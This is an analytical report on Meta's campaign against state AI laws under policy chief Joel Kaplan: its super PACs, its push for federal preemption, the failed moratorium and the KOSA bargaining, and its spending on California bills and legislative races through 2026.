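# Meta's campaign against state AI regulation under Joel Kaplan

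## What does Meta object to in state AI laws, and what is Joel Kaplan's part?

In August 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, began spending corporate money on state elections to prevent state laws on artificial intelligence (AI). It started with a fund for California, where it has its headquarters, and in September it announced a second for the rest of the country. Throughout, it argued that the federal government should set the rules for AI. Joel Kaplan, a former aide to President George W. Bush, led Meta's policy organisation as chief global affairs officer. On 20 October 2026, two weeks before the midterm elections, news came that he would leave in 2027.

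### Why the states write the rules

American states regulate AI largely because Congress has not. By December 2026, Congress had passed no general AI law. Axios (2025) wrote in May of that year that states had learned to act for themselves after Congress failed for years to pass even a basic privacy law. By September, 38 states had adopted new AI laws in 2025, according to a count by the National Conference of State Legislatures that Quartz reported.

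Some of the bills at issue put safety duties on companies that build the largest models. The best known, California's SB 53, became law in 2025 and, according to MeriTalk, requires large developers to report details of their safety measures. Another California bill, SB 243, regulates companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, to protect minors and vulnerable users, according to *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation as state policies mount*. The usual example for automated decisions is Colorado's 2024 law, which requires developers of high-risk systems to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, as Marketplace explained in *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025). The newest disputes are over data centres' electricity use, water use and noise. In November 2026, voters in many states decided on ballot measures against data centres, and nearly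 all the measures passed, Rudl (2026) reported in *Die neuen Powerplayer bei Meta*.

Meta uses super PACs to influence who writes such laws. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. Its uncoordinated spending for or against a candidate, on advertising or mail for example, is called an independent expenditure. Super PACs often pool money from several donors. Meta's first, Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California (META California), had one corporate sponsor and operated in only one state. Nguyen (2025), in *Meta created its own super PAC to politically kneecap its AI rivals*, considered this far more unusual than the industry-wide fund announced on the same day.

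The other half of Meta's programme is federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Only Congress can do this. A president cannot override state laws automatically, as the law firm Loeb & Loeb noted in *President Trump's Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence"* (2025), so President Trump had to use other means when he signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025.

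### The patchwork argument

The patchwork argument is that differing state laws raise costs and slow development enough to harm American companies. Meta's people have made parts of this argument in several places.

Meta objects first to the number of state proposals. When it launched the American Technology Excellence Project, its super PAC for states outside California, spokesperson Rachel Holland said that states had introduced 1,100 technology proposals that year, many of them poorly crafted in the company's view, Axios reported in *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation*. A month earlier, Meta had warned that the regulatory environment in California, where legislators had introduced more than 50 AI bills, could "block AI progress", according to Fox Business in *Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates*.

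Meta also argues that so many bills would make compliance costly. In *Inside the AI race*, a conversation with Axios' publisher that ran as a message from Meta in about autumn 2025, Kaplan gave the same figure of roughly 1,100 bills and said they would create a patchwork that was "quite difficult for companies to comply with". Brian Rice, then Meta's vice president of public policy, said inconsistent regulations threatened innovation and investment. In these statements, neither man estimated what compliance would cost or named two state laws that a company could not obey at the same time. This is a real gap, because the rest of Meta's case depends on the claim about cost.

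Kaplan also cited competition with China to present a business expense as a national concern. He said that China would invest a trillion dollars in AI by 2030, that the American lead was small, and that the competitive open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had been a wake-up call. By this argument, rules that slow American developers would help a rival whose government clears obstacles. He concluded that AI was so important to the economy and national security that it should be regulated at the federal level.

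Asked whether any place was getting AI regulation right, Kaplan chose the federal government. Earlier in the conversation, he had praised the Trump administration's AI Action Plan for removing obstacles to investment in energy and data. On the gravest dangers, such as chemical, nuclear or biological ones, he pointed to the safety frameworks that Meta and other companies publish. SB 53 makes that kind of disclosure a legal duty. So the disagreement is partly about whether companies should face binding rules at all, as well as which government should make them.

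On parental control, however, Meta is asking for more regulation. Holland listed "putting parents in charge" of children's experience of apps and AI among the super PAC's three aims, alongside AI progress and American technology leadership. On its political engagement page, Meta complains that a patchwork of teen-safety laws is cumbersome for parents, and it asks for legislation requiring app stores to verify ages and get a parent's approval before a child downloads an app. Much of that work would fall to Apple and Google, which run the main app stores. SB 243 instead tries to protect children by putting duties on chatbot operators.

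### How much do the laws conflict?

The figure of 1,100 counts proposals, and most proposals fail. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025), written for the Consumer Federation of America, makes this point using a Vanderbilt University database of 1,065 state AI bills active in 2025. Governors had signed 219 of them, about a fifth. Some AI bills only create a task force or allocate funds. In a narrower tracker, limited to bills that govern private companies and apply across sectors, Winters and Weiland found 56 bills, six of which had passed. They also found that 136 of the 219 new laws came from states Trump had won in 2024, which is evidence against blaming a few large Democratic states.

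The drop from 1,100 to six greatly weakens Meta's use of its number. But the narrow tracker leaves out laws aimed at a single use of AI, and a law on companion chatbots, for example, can matter a great deal to Meta without affecting most companies.

The number of state laws also doesn't show how much they conflict, since laws can differ and still be compatible. If one state asks for a short safety report and another for a long one, a developer can write the long one and send it to both. The burden then depends on the strictest large state and very little on how many states have acted. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) looked for such a state in September 2025 and found none about to set national policy by default. State bills on AI developers mostly dealt with transparency. Colorado had gone further, but other states had so far declined to follow, and its own leaders were already considering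 revisions. States also borrow from one another, which makes their laws more similar. Representative Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, relied on this similarity when she argued in March 2026 that state rules should stand, as Axios reported in *The U.S. Constitution should protect state-level AI regulation, Rep. Ross says* (2026).

Colorado is still the best evidence on Meta's side. Its Democratic governor, Jared Polis, asked Congress to preempt state AI laws like the one his own state had passed, warning of a "complex compliance regime" for developers and for the businesses that use their systems. His complaint deserves more weight than a company's because it concerns his own state's law. Thierer cited it to a House hearing in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, along with older cases in which Congress had preempted state rules, including those on aviation, railroads,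 and food and drug safety. Carnegie thought universal preemption was probably unnecessary, but it found the case for federal rules strongest in model development, which SB 53 covers. A single national standard for developers of large models is therefore easier to defend than broad preemption of state AI laws.

The harder question for Meta is what would replace the state laws, which protect people against particular harms: discrimination by automated systems in Colorado, the copying of voices and likenesses in Tennessee, and chatbots that may hurt children in California. If Congress overrides these laws without replacing them, people lose those protections. A federal law can also protect people less than the state laws it displaces. A bipartisan group of 44 state attorneys general made that objection to a House child-safety bill, whose preemption clause would limit stronger state protections,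 according to *44 AGs Oppose the House's Industry-Written KIDS Act*, by the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies.

*The AI Industry's Revealed Preference for a State Patchwork* argues that if the patchwork of state laws did as much damage as the industry claims, companies would name the federal guardrails they could accept in exchange for preemption, and that for the most part they have not. The paper criticizes the industry as a whole. Meta can cite its app-store proposal, which is concrete enough but puts no duty on the developers of AI models.

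### Kaplan's job and the European code

Kaplan served as a Marine artillery officer, clerked for Justice Antonin Scalia and became Bush's deputy chief of staff for policy, according to Meta's biography, *Joel Kaplan*. He joined the company in 2011 to run its US public policy. In January 2025 he replaced Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, as head of global policy. Semafor, in *Meta will appoint Republican Joel Kaplan to lead global policy team* (2025), linked the change to Trump's return to office three weeks later. Kevin Martin, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, succeeded Kaplan as vice president for global policy, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta's Clegg to exit, Kaplan promoted to global affairs chief* (2025). Rice and Greg Maurer, another policy executive, worked in the same organisation.

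Kaplan's best-known act on AI regulation concerned Europe. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The Center for AI Safety explained in *AI Safety Newsletter #59* that the EU's AI Act required developers to assess and reduce systemic risks without specifying how, and that the code was meant to clarify how to comply. Companies that signed could expect more legal certainty, while those that didn't could expect more inspections.

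On 18 July Kaplan announced on LinkedIn that Meta would not sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He said the code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures far beyond the scope of the AI Act. He also cited a letter in which more than 40 large European businesses asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock", and shared their fear that over-reach would throttle frontier models in Europe and stunt companies hoping to build on them. *Meta rejects EU's AI Code of Practice* (Music Business Worldwide) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would sign.

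Much of this matches the case against state laws: uncertainty for developers, rules that reach too far, and harm to companies that build or use AI. The arguments about China and parental control are missing. But the code was a single text for the whole European Union, so Meta couldn't object to a patchwork of rules and refused it because of its contents. It is therefore hard to believe that Meta wants only uniformity from Washington, and it would probably raise some of the same objections to a strict federal law.

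### Kaplan and the state campaign

Kaplan is connected to the super PACs mainly through his position. Meta states that its "Head of Global Policy" oversees all corporate political activity, including lobbying and contributions, and it names four committees through which it supports state candidates. These are META California, the American Technology Excellence Project, the Forge the Future Project, which backs Republicans, and Making Our Tomorrow, which backs Democrats. Meta does not say who holds the title. It could refer to Kaplan, who led the global policy team, or to Martin, whose post it resembles more closely. Either way, the responsibility appears to lie within the organisation that Kaplan headed.

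Kaplan's own statements cover only the patchwork argument and his preference for federal regulation. The known public statements about the super PACs come from Rice, Meta's spokespeople and Brian Baker, the Republican strategist who helps run the American Technology Excellence Project. It would be surprising if spending of this size had gone ahead without Kaplan's approval, but this is an inference that no known statement by him or Meta confirms.

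Meta's policy leadership is changing. Allen (2026), in *Joel Kaplan leaving Meta after 15 years as policy chief*, reported that Kaplan would stay through the midterms and into 2027. Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president and vice chairman, is taking on external affairs in addition to her work on building AI infrastructure. C.J. Mahoney, the chief legal officer, is taking on policy responsibilities. Both served in Trump's first administration. Hoffman (2026), in *Meta shifts policy chief ahead of US midterm elections*, reported the news alongside forecasts of large Democratic gains, though Allen gave no reason for the departure. Rice, who spoke for the super PAC at its launch, had been promoted to head of US government affairs earlier in the year.

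## How has Meta sought a federal law that overrides state AI laws?

In March 2025, when the White House invited comments on a planned AI Action Plan, Meta submitted a document asking for "federal preemption of state laws that conflict with the Administration's pro-innovation agenda", according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. It also warned that fragmented state rules would raise compliance costs, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. State law was a minor theme of the document. Most of it argued for open models, which anyone can download and build on, and the word "safety" did not appear in it, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*.

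The request is loosely worded. It mentions an administration's agenda, which Congress would first have to turn into law, and it doesn't name a federal rule to replace the state ones. Some other companies were more specific. Obsolete reports that OpenAI wanted preemption with a "purely voluntary" national framework, while Google wanted a national framework for the most advanced ("frontier") models, focused on national security. Microsoft and Anthropic did not mention preemption. TechNet, a trade group whose members include Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, went further than Meta in one respect by suggesting a moratorium. In this debate, a moratorium means a federal bar on making or enforcing state AI laws for a set period. TechNet's version covered only laws on developing frontier models and would have ended once national standards existed.

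The White House plan, published in July, called for a review of whether states' AI rules undermined the aims of related federal funding, and asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to examine whether those rules interfered with its work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Plan Thwarting State AI Laws to Spur Preemption Fights* (2025). Meta did better on data-centre permits. Both of its recommendations on them appeared in the final plan, according to Dinesh's *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a student paper from Georgetown University.

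### The ten-year moratorium

The House had already tried something much broader in May 2025, when it passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, tied the ban to broadband grants so that it would count as a budget measure and need only a simple majority. Under the later Senate text, a state that accepted part of $500 million in new grants would have had to comply with the ban or risk losing its share of a $42.5 billion broadband programme. Obsolete reported that Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had counted more than 200 state laws that the provision would probably have overridden.

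This bare moratorium would have blocked state AI regulation without putting any federal AI rules in place. Congress can also preempt state laws by replacing them with a national standard, as it did for food labels in 1990. Obsolete says Congress had never really passed a bare moratorium before. That is slightly too strong, because the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 froze new state taxes on internet access without creating a federal one, although a tax freeze does not remove anyone's protection from harm.

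The main objection to a moratorium alone is that it would block state laws without putting federal rules in their place. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in the New York Times that states would lose the ability to act while the country had "no national policy as a backstop". Even Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who promoted the ban in the House, had told a conference that February, "We can't preempt something with nothing."

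Supporters replied that general laws already cover AI. In *AI Action Plan Should Uphold Free Speech, Promote Open Source Models*, the think tank TechFreedom called the idea that AI is unregulated a "widespread myth" and wanted the government to enforce existing laws before writing new ones. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025) pointed to agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. Cruz also revised his text in late June so that states could still pass "tech-neutral" laws, such as general consumer protection, even if they affected AI.

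This reply works well for some harms, such as racial discrimination in hiring, which is illegal whether or not the employer uses software. But the reply works badly for California's SB 53, which is meant to make developers report their safety measures before anything has gone wrong. A general ban on deceiving customers does not require such reports.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) called the ban a top priority for Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, but added that companies had largely left the lobbying to trade associations. Chip Pickering, a former congressman and the chief executive of one such association, INCOMPAS, lobbied for the ban on behalf of members including Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*. AppleInsider's *Meta, Amazon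 and more want 10 year ban on states regulating AI* noted that none of those four companies would comment to the Financial Times, which broke the story.

Meta has a more direct financial link to American Edge, an advocacy group it has backed with tens of millions of dollars. American Edge said it was spending seven figures on advertisements for the moratorium. An unnamed technology lobbyist told Obsolete that the big companies all wanted the moratorium but feared that asking for it outright would look greedy. The lobbyist attributed the moratorium to Andreessen Horowitz. Meta is on record asking for preemption in general, but the evidence that it wanted this particular moratorium comes from reporters and from groups it belonged to or funded.

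The moratorium divided Republicans. Seventeen Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and the conservative Heritage Foundation opposed it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from unauthorised AI copying, agreed with Cruz to shorten it to five years and exempt some state laws. The deal collapsed during the final night of voting. Blackburn then joined Democrats in proposing to remove the moratorium, and early on 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against removal, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*.

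### The defence bill and the executive order

In August, the month Meta announced its California super PAC, Meta, OpenAI and Google were again pressing the White House and Congress to block state AI rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025).

By November the effort had moved to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, led the drive, and technology lobbyists also pushed for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). It is unclear how much of that pressure came from Meta. Republican leaders considered combining preemption with rules on children's online safety, a pairing that returned the next year. Congress declined to enact a moratorium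 for the second time in 2025, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026).

In December Trump turned to an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). An executive order only instructs federal officials, so companies must still obey state laws.

An executive order can make it more expensive for a state to keep its AI law. Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws* (2025) reported that an earlier draft relied on lawsuits against states and on withholding federal funds. Trump used both in the signed order, telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to make some broadband money conditional. But a judge can strike down a state law only if it violates the Constitution or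 conflicts with valid federal law. The order doesn't create a new federal law, so the task force has to rely on existing ones. The threat to funding may matter more, especially to poorer states.

Federal agencies face a similar limit, because they have only the powers that Congress gives them. "The FCC lacks the statutory authority to preempt state AI laws," a TechFreedom lawyer said in *On AI Regulation, FCC, FTC Must Stay Within Statutory Authority*. The California Attorney General urged the FCC to leave the decision to Congress. He warned that a broad reading of the agency's powers could stop a state court from disciplining a lawyer who electronically filed a brief full of invented citations. TechFreedom's agreement carries some weight because the group favours light regulation of AI. In November 2026, the Electronic Privacy Information Center was still arguing that no president or agency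 could erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

### Preemption in exchange for child safety

The National Governors Association's *In Summary* explains that Trump's order also directed officials to draft recommendations for Congress. The White House released them on 20 March 2026. It asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to set a minimally burdensome national standard, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026). The recommendations also included protecting children and keeping electricity costs down. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, objected that the plan would override state laws without "clear, enforceable federal guardrails", Common Dreams reported. The same day, he and dozens of other House Democrats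 introduced a bill to repeal the December order, according to Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026).

Two attempts to turn the idea into law followed in June. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it included federal rules for frontier developers. It could still have overridden three state laws on those developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock considered it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but judged that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written. Adding a federal standard therefore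 answers the objection about a gap only if the standard is worth roughly what the states give up.

In the other attempt, the White House offered to back bills on children's safety and deepfakes in exchange for preemption of some state AI laws, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium, led the Senate side of the talks. Her office said the deal would not include "blanket preemption", as IAPP's *The plan to trade kids safety rules for AI preemption* noted.

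Meta's interest in the deal came through the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), the package's main child-safety bill, which would require social media platforms to make a reasonable effort to protect minors from some harms, including compulsive use. Meta helped derail the bill in 2024 and still opposed it in 2025, but announced its support in June 2026. *Why Did Meta Change Its Mind* cites a POLITICO report that Meta changed sides because the package would override state AI laws and make Apple's and Google's app stores verify ages. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that opposes KOSA, said in its *Statement* (2026) that AI preemption is what the companies "really want."

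Reuters described a different bargain on 18 June. A source told Godoy (2026) that Meta had offered to drop its opposition in exchange for a provision giving it legal immunity. The provision would have protected platforms from child-harm claims when Meta faced thousands of lawsuits from young users and their families, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Lobbies Congress for Protection From Child-Harm Lawsuits* (2026). It appeared beside language preempting state laws on children's online safety and privacy, which is separate from preempting AI laws.

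Both accounts could be true, since Meta could have asked for several things at once, but they make its motive harder to determine. Meta had already asked publicly for age checks in app stores and had an obvious reason to want protection from lawsuits. Either concession could have made KOSA acceptable to Meta even without preemption of state AI laws. The link to preemption is credible and rests on press reports of the negotiations.

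The trade did not go through. In late June the House passed its own child-safety package, the KIDS Act, which left out preemption of state AI laws and let states adopt stronger protections for children, according to *Kids safety package wins House approval* from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who sponsored KOSA with Blackburn, said preemption "should not be a part of it, period", Axios reported in *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026).

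In August Meta settled with US states over claims that its products harmed children. A Meta official told reporters that legislation would have been better because it would also bind competitors, but "we didn't get there this Congress", according to Axios' *Meta settlement highlights Congress deadlock on kids' online safety* (2026).

### Lobbying money and the bills of December 2026

Meta spent $26.29 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than any other technology company. According to Axios, it spent nearly $6 million in the second quarter of 2026, again the most in the industry. People outside the company can't tell how much of this money went toward preemption, because federal disclosures give a total for each quarter and list the bills and issues that lobbyists worked on, without dividing the money among them.

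Dinesh found that Meta lobbied on 43 bills and resolutions in 2024, 11 of which mentioned AI, algorithms or deepfakes in their titles. That does not show that a quarter of Meta's lobbying money went on AI, because one bill can take up far more of a lobbyist's time than another. A search of titles would also have missed KOSA and the budget bill that carried the moratorium. Trade groups such as INCOMPAS file their own reports, so work they did for Meta's benefit appears under their names.

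In September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, signed the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, so it does not override state laws. Meta needs a federal statute for that. The accord is closer to the safety frameworks that companies publish for themselves than to such a statute. Kaplan had offered those frameworks as reassurance a year earlier.

The bills in Congress had meanwhile moved away from the preemption Meta wanted. By December, none of the three main proposals on frontier AI would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). The FRONTIER Act grew out of the June Obernolte–Trahan draft, which had proposed three years of preemption. A supporter quoted by Capitol Releases called the act the latest version of their framework. The MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a company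 released an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None had become law. If one did, Meta would have to follow both the new federal rules and any stricter California rules.

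## How did Meta lobby and spend in California?

California enacted 42 AI laws in the ten years to 2024, more than any other state, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta launches super PAC focused on AI-friendly candidates*. In the first half of September 2025, the Legislature passed three more bills that would directly affect Meta's business: SB 53 on the largest AI models, SB 243 on companion chatbots, and AB 1064 on chatbots that children use. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, signed SB 53 and SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064.

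### Three bills in 2025

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 53 after Newsom vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Meta had opposed SB 1047. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. It also protects whistleblowers. Developers do not need the state's approval to release a model.

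Meta lobbied against SB 53, according to TechBriefly's *Meta launches super PAC to back pro-AI candidates* (2025). Cryptopolitan's *Meta launches super PAC to back California candidates opposing strict AI rules* (2025) makes the milder claim that the company was trying to soften legislation. Both articles rely on Politico's reporting, so they amount to one source. State lobbying reports can't show which account is right, because a company must list the bills it lobbied on but not the side it took.

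The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, two trade groups that Meta belongs to, openly opposed SB 53. Meta says on its political engagement page that membership doesn't mean it endorses everything a group does. When Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, a Meta spokesperson called it a positive step towards balanced regulation. Meta most likely worked to weaken the bill and found the result acceptable, although it had refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice in July.

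SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must regularly remind the user to take a break and must take steps to prevent sexually explicit material. Amendments removed some of the stricter provisions, including one against reward features that encourage compulsive use. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, then withdrew its support.

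AB 1064 went much further and would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbot was not foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual conversation. That standard is hard for a language model to meet because its makers can't predict everything it might produce. TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, another group Meta belongs to, opposed the bill. Newsom vetoed it on 13 October, the day he signed SB 243, saying such broad limits could end up banning minors from using the products altogether.

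Meta had a particular stake in these two bills. On 14 August, Reuters had reported that the company's internal rules allowed its chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was real and said it had removed those passages. Twelve days later, it announced its California super PAC and said its aims included parents' control over their children's technology.

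In 2026 the industry also lobbied on about half a dozen bills on data centres, according to Johnson and Kimelman's (2026) report for the news site CalMatters, *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle*.

### META California

Meta confirmed its plans for META California on 26 August 2025, according to The Jakarta Post's *Meta to back pro-AI candidates in California* (2025). Rice and Maurer were the committee's principal officers. Rice said it would support candidates "regardless of party" who recognised California's role in AI development. In response, Newsom's office told Fox Business that California had not become a centre of innovation "by turning its back on new technology" and that the governor wanted growth with guardrails.

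Meta put $20 million into its committee, META California, which later refunded $3 million. CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) dates the transfer to July 2025, while other accounts give August, when the committee was announced. If July is right, Meta funded the committee weeks before the public heard of it. On either date, the money was available before the final votes on SB 53.

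Meta had no partners in META California, so it could choose candidates to suit its own interests but would take any blame alone. Companies that share a super PAC have to agree on whom to support, but each can leave the public argument to the group. Rick Hasen, an election law professor at UCLA, told Nguyen that the arrangement let Zuckerberg spend the company's money on his own political choices. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so other shareholders can't overrule him. Meta says that executives' personal preferences do not influence its contributions and that a committee of independent directors oversees its contribution policy.

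California law also makes such a committee easy to trace. A committee that gets at least 80 per cent of its money from one organisation counts as sponsored, and its name must include the sponsor's. META California's name does this with an acronym for "Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across". California Leads, to which Meta and Google each gave $5 million in 2025, has no donor above 80 per cent, so its name doesn't have to include a donor's. Its advertisements must still list its largest contributors.

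### What Meta spent in 2025

Meta spent nearly $30 million to influence California politics in 2025, according to CalMatters. Several other reported figures are parts of that total, so adding them together would count some money twice.

| Meta's spending in California, 2025 | Amount | How it fits the total |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions to 44 committees | More than $25 million | Part of the nearly $30 million |
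| META California | $20 million | Included in the contributions |
| California Leads | $5 million | Included in the contributions |
| Lobbying state officials | At least $4.6 million | Part of the nearly $30 million |
| Payments to nonprofits at officials' request | $1.245 million | Apparently additional |

The last row is based on a calculation. Contributions and lobbying already come to about $29.6 million, and adding the payments to nonprofits would bring the total to nearly $31 million. California calls these behested payments, which a company makes to a charity or other outside organisation at an official's request. Meta made 34 of them, at the request of Newsom and legislators of both parties. Newsom's spokesperson told CalMatters that such payments do not influence state decisions. No evidence links them to the veto of AB 1064, although they give critics a reason to ask whether they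 influenced it.

Apart from the two large transfers, Meta's campaign contributions were ordinary. The company gave $150,000 to the California Democratic Party and up to $5,900 each to 20 sitting legislators of both parties, who together received at most $118,000.

The lobbying figure was far higher than in any other year since Meta began lobbying in Sacramento in 2010. Google spent more than $3.5 million on lobbying in 2025, Anthropic more than $200,000 and OpenAI more than $155,000. Meta can easily afford such sums. Its revenue that year was $201 billion, or about $30 million every 80 minutes. Jim Ross, a campaign consultant, told CalMatters that even the $39 million spent by all the AI and cryptocurrency companies it examined was "not a huge amount of money" in statewide politics. A few million dollars has much more effect in a single legislative district.

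### The legislative races of 2026

California Leads ended 2025 with more than $9.5 million in cash. Its only donors by then were Meta, Google and the venture capital firm SV Angel. By the November election it had spent $17 million, mostly on moderate Democrats running against more left-leaning ones (Wolffe, 2026, *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races*). The group said its donors did not pick the candidates (Simple News Channel, 2026, *‘Woke up the sleeping giant’*), so its choices are weaker evidence of what Meta wanted than META California's choices would be.

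A second committee, Grow California, spent $24 million on similar candidates. Its main funders are Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, and Tim Draper, a venture capitalist. Meta is not among them, but the two committees often supported the same candidates.

The best-documented case is Assembly District 67, in Orange and Los Angeles counties. California's primaries put all candidates on one ballot, and the top two advance regardless of party. In April, internal polling showed Ada Briceño, a labour leader endorsed by the state Democratic Party, ahead of Mark Pulido, a Cerritos councilmember. Interest groups then spent $9.2 million attacking her and promoting him before the primary on 2 June. Most of it came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen. Two cardrooms spent $500,000 on her side. Pulido advanced and won the seat in November. Briceño told Wolffe that the money had "absolutely"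 got him through the primary.

She may well be right, given the imbalance, but an internal poll taken two months before a vote is an unreliable baseline, and Meta paid for only part of the effort. California Leads itself spent more than $1.25 million supporting Pulido, according to *The Astroturf Network Goes Statewide* (Firstenberg, 2026), an article for the Phoenix Project, which campaigns against the influence of wealthy technology donors. The committee also spent more than $820,000 supporting David Penaloza in Santa Ana and more than $1.66 million supporting Andrae Gonzales in Bakersfield. Firstenberg describes these sums as donations to the candidates, but they must be independent expenditures, since state law limits a direct donation to a legislative candidate to $5,900 per election.

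Very little of the advertising was about AI. Firstenberg found that both committees carefully avoided mentioning the technology industry. California Leads' advertisements for Gonzales featured a union electrician, and its candidates talked about housing, schools and the cost of living. Briceño and Jessie Lopez, whom Grow California also attacked, had both called for AI regulation. But voters who chose Pulido over Briceño had probably not been asked to think about AI, so his victory is weak evidence of what the district wants done about it.

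Big Tech did badly in the primary for governor but well in those for the Legislature, so the Bloomberg columnist Smith (2026) was only partly right to call it a clear loser two days later in *Tech Bet Big on California — and Voters Shrugged*. By Firstenberg's count, 11 of the 12 legislative candidates whom California Leads or Grow California supported had advanced. In November, almost all the candidates favoured by the technology-funded super PACs won, and at least nine Democrats with business backing were set to enter the Legislature.

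Political analysts told KQED that the committees had mostly won by supporting Democrats in safe Democratic districts (*Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins*, 2026). Such candidates need little help to beat a Republican in November, so their wins are weaker evidence that the spending worked. If the money mattered, it mattered most in the June primary or in November contests between two Democrats.

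California Leads did badly when it supported Republicans. Holtzclaw (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley PACs' $50M Investment in Legislative Moderates Paid Off* that Senator Tony Strickland, Assemblymember Greg Wallis and Ed Musgrove, a Senate candidate in San Diego, all lost. A national Democratic wave worked against them. In a North Bay Assembly district, a super PAC with two billionaire funders and no Meta money spent nearly $4 million on a Democrat who also lost. The winner, Jackie Elward, was a progressive Democrat supported by labour unions. The spending became a campaign issue, and Elward used it to present herself as the candidate of working people.

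### Meta's share of the money

Johnson and Kimelman found on 30 October that technology interests had supplied at least 20 per cent of all contributions to outside groups active in legislative races. Wolffe later found that Grow California and California Leads alone made 30 per cent of independent expenditures in those races. The two percentages measure different things, since Johnson and Kimelman counted contributions to committees, some of which may have spent the money on other contests, while Wolffe counted spending on the legislative races.

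Neither figure gives Meta's share. California Leads spent $17 million, about 12 per cent of independent spending on legislative races. Meta and Google gave it equal amounts in 2025. If they continued to do so, Meta paid for at most half of that $17 million, or roughly 6 per cent of all independent spending on those races. This estimate excludes anything META California spent on them.

Individual billionaires spent more, often for other reasons. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin gave $25 million to a group fighting a proposed tax on billionaires, according to Firstenberg. Brin, Larsen and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, together with affiliated companies, gave $331 million to federal and California campaigns in 2026, according to a report by advocacy groups covered by the Times of San Diego (2026). Meta's known California contributions are modest by comparison. Much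 of the "tech money" concerned taxes, cryptocurrency or the power of unions, so it is misleading to treat it all as one campaign against AI regulation.

### The race for governor

AB 1064 had shown how much the governor's signature matters, and Newsom could not run again. Many of Silicon Valley's richest donors supported Matt Mahan, the mayor of San Jose, who won less than 4 per cent of the vote. Fortune (2026) reported that committees backing him had raised more than $25 million by early May, with contributions from Brin, the venture capitalist Michael Moritz and Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman.

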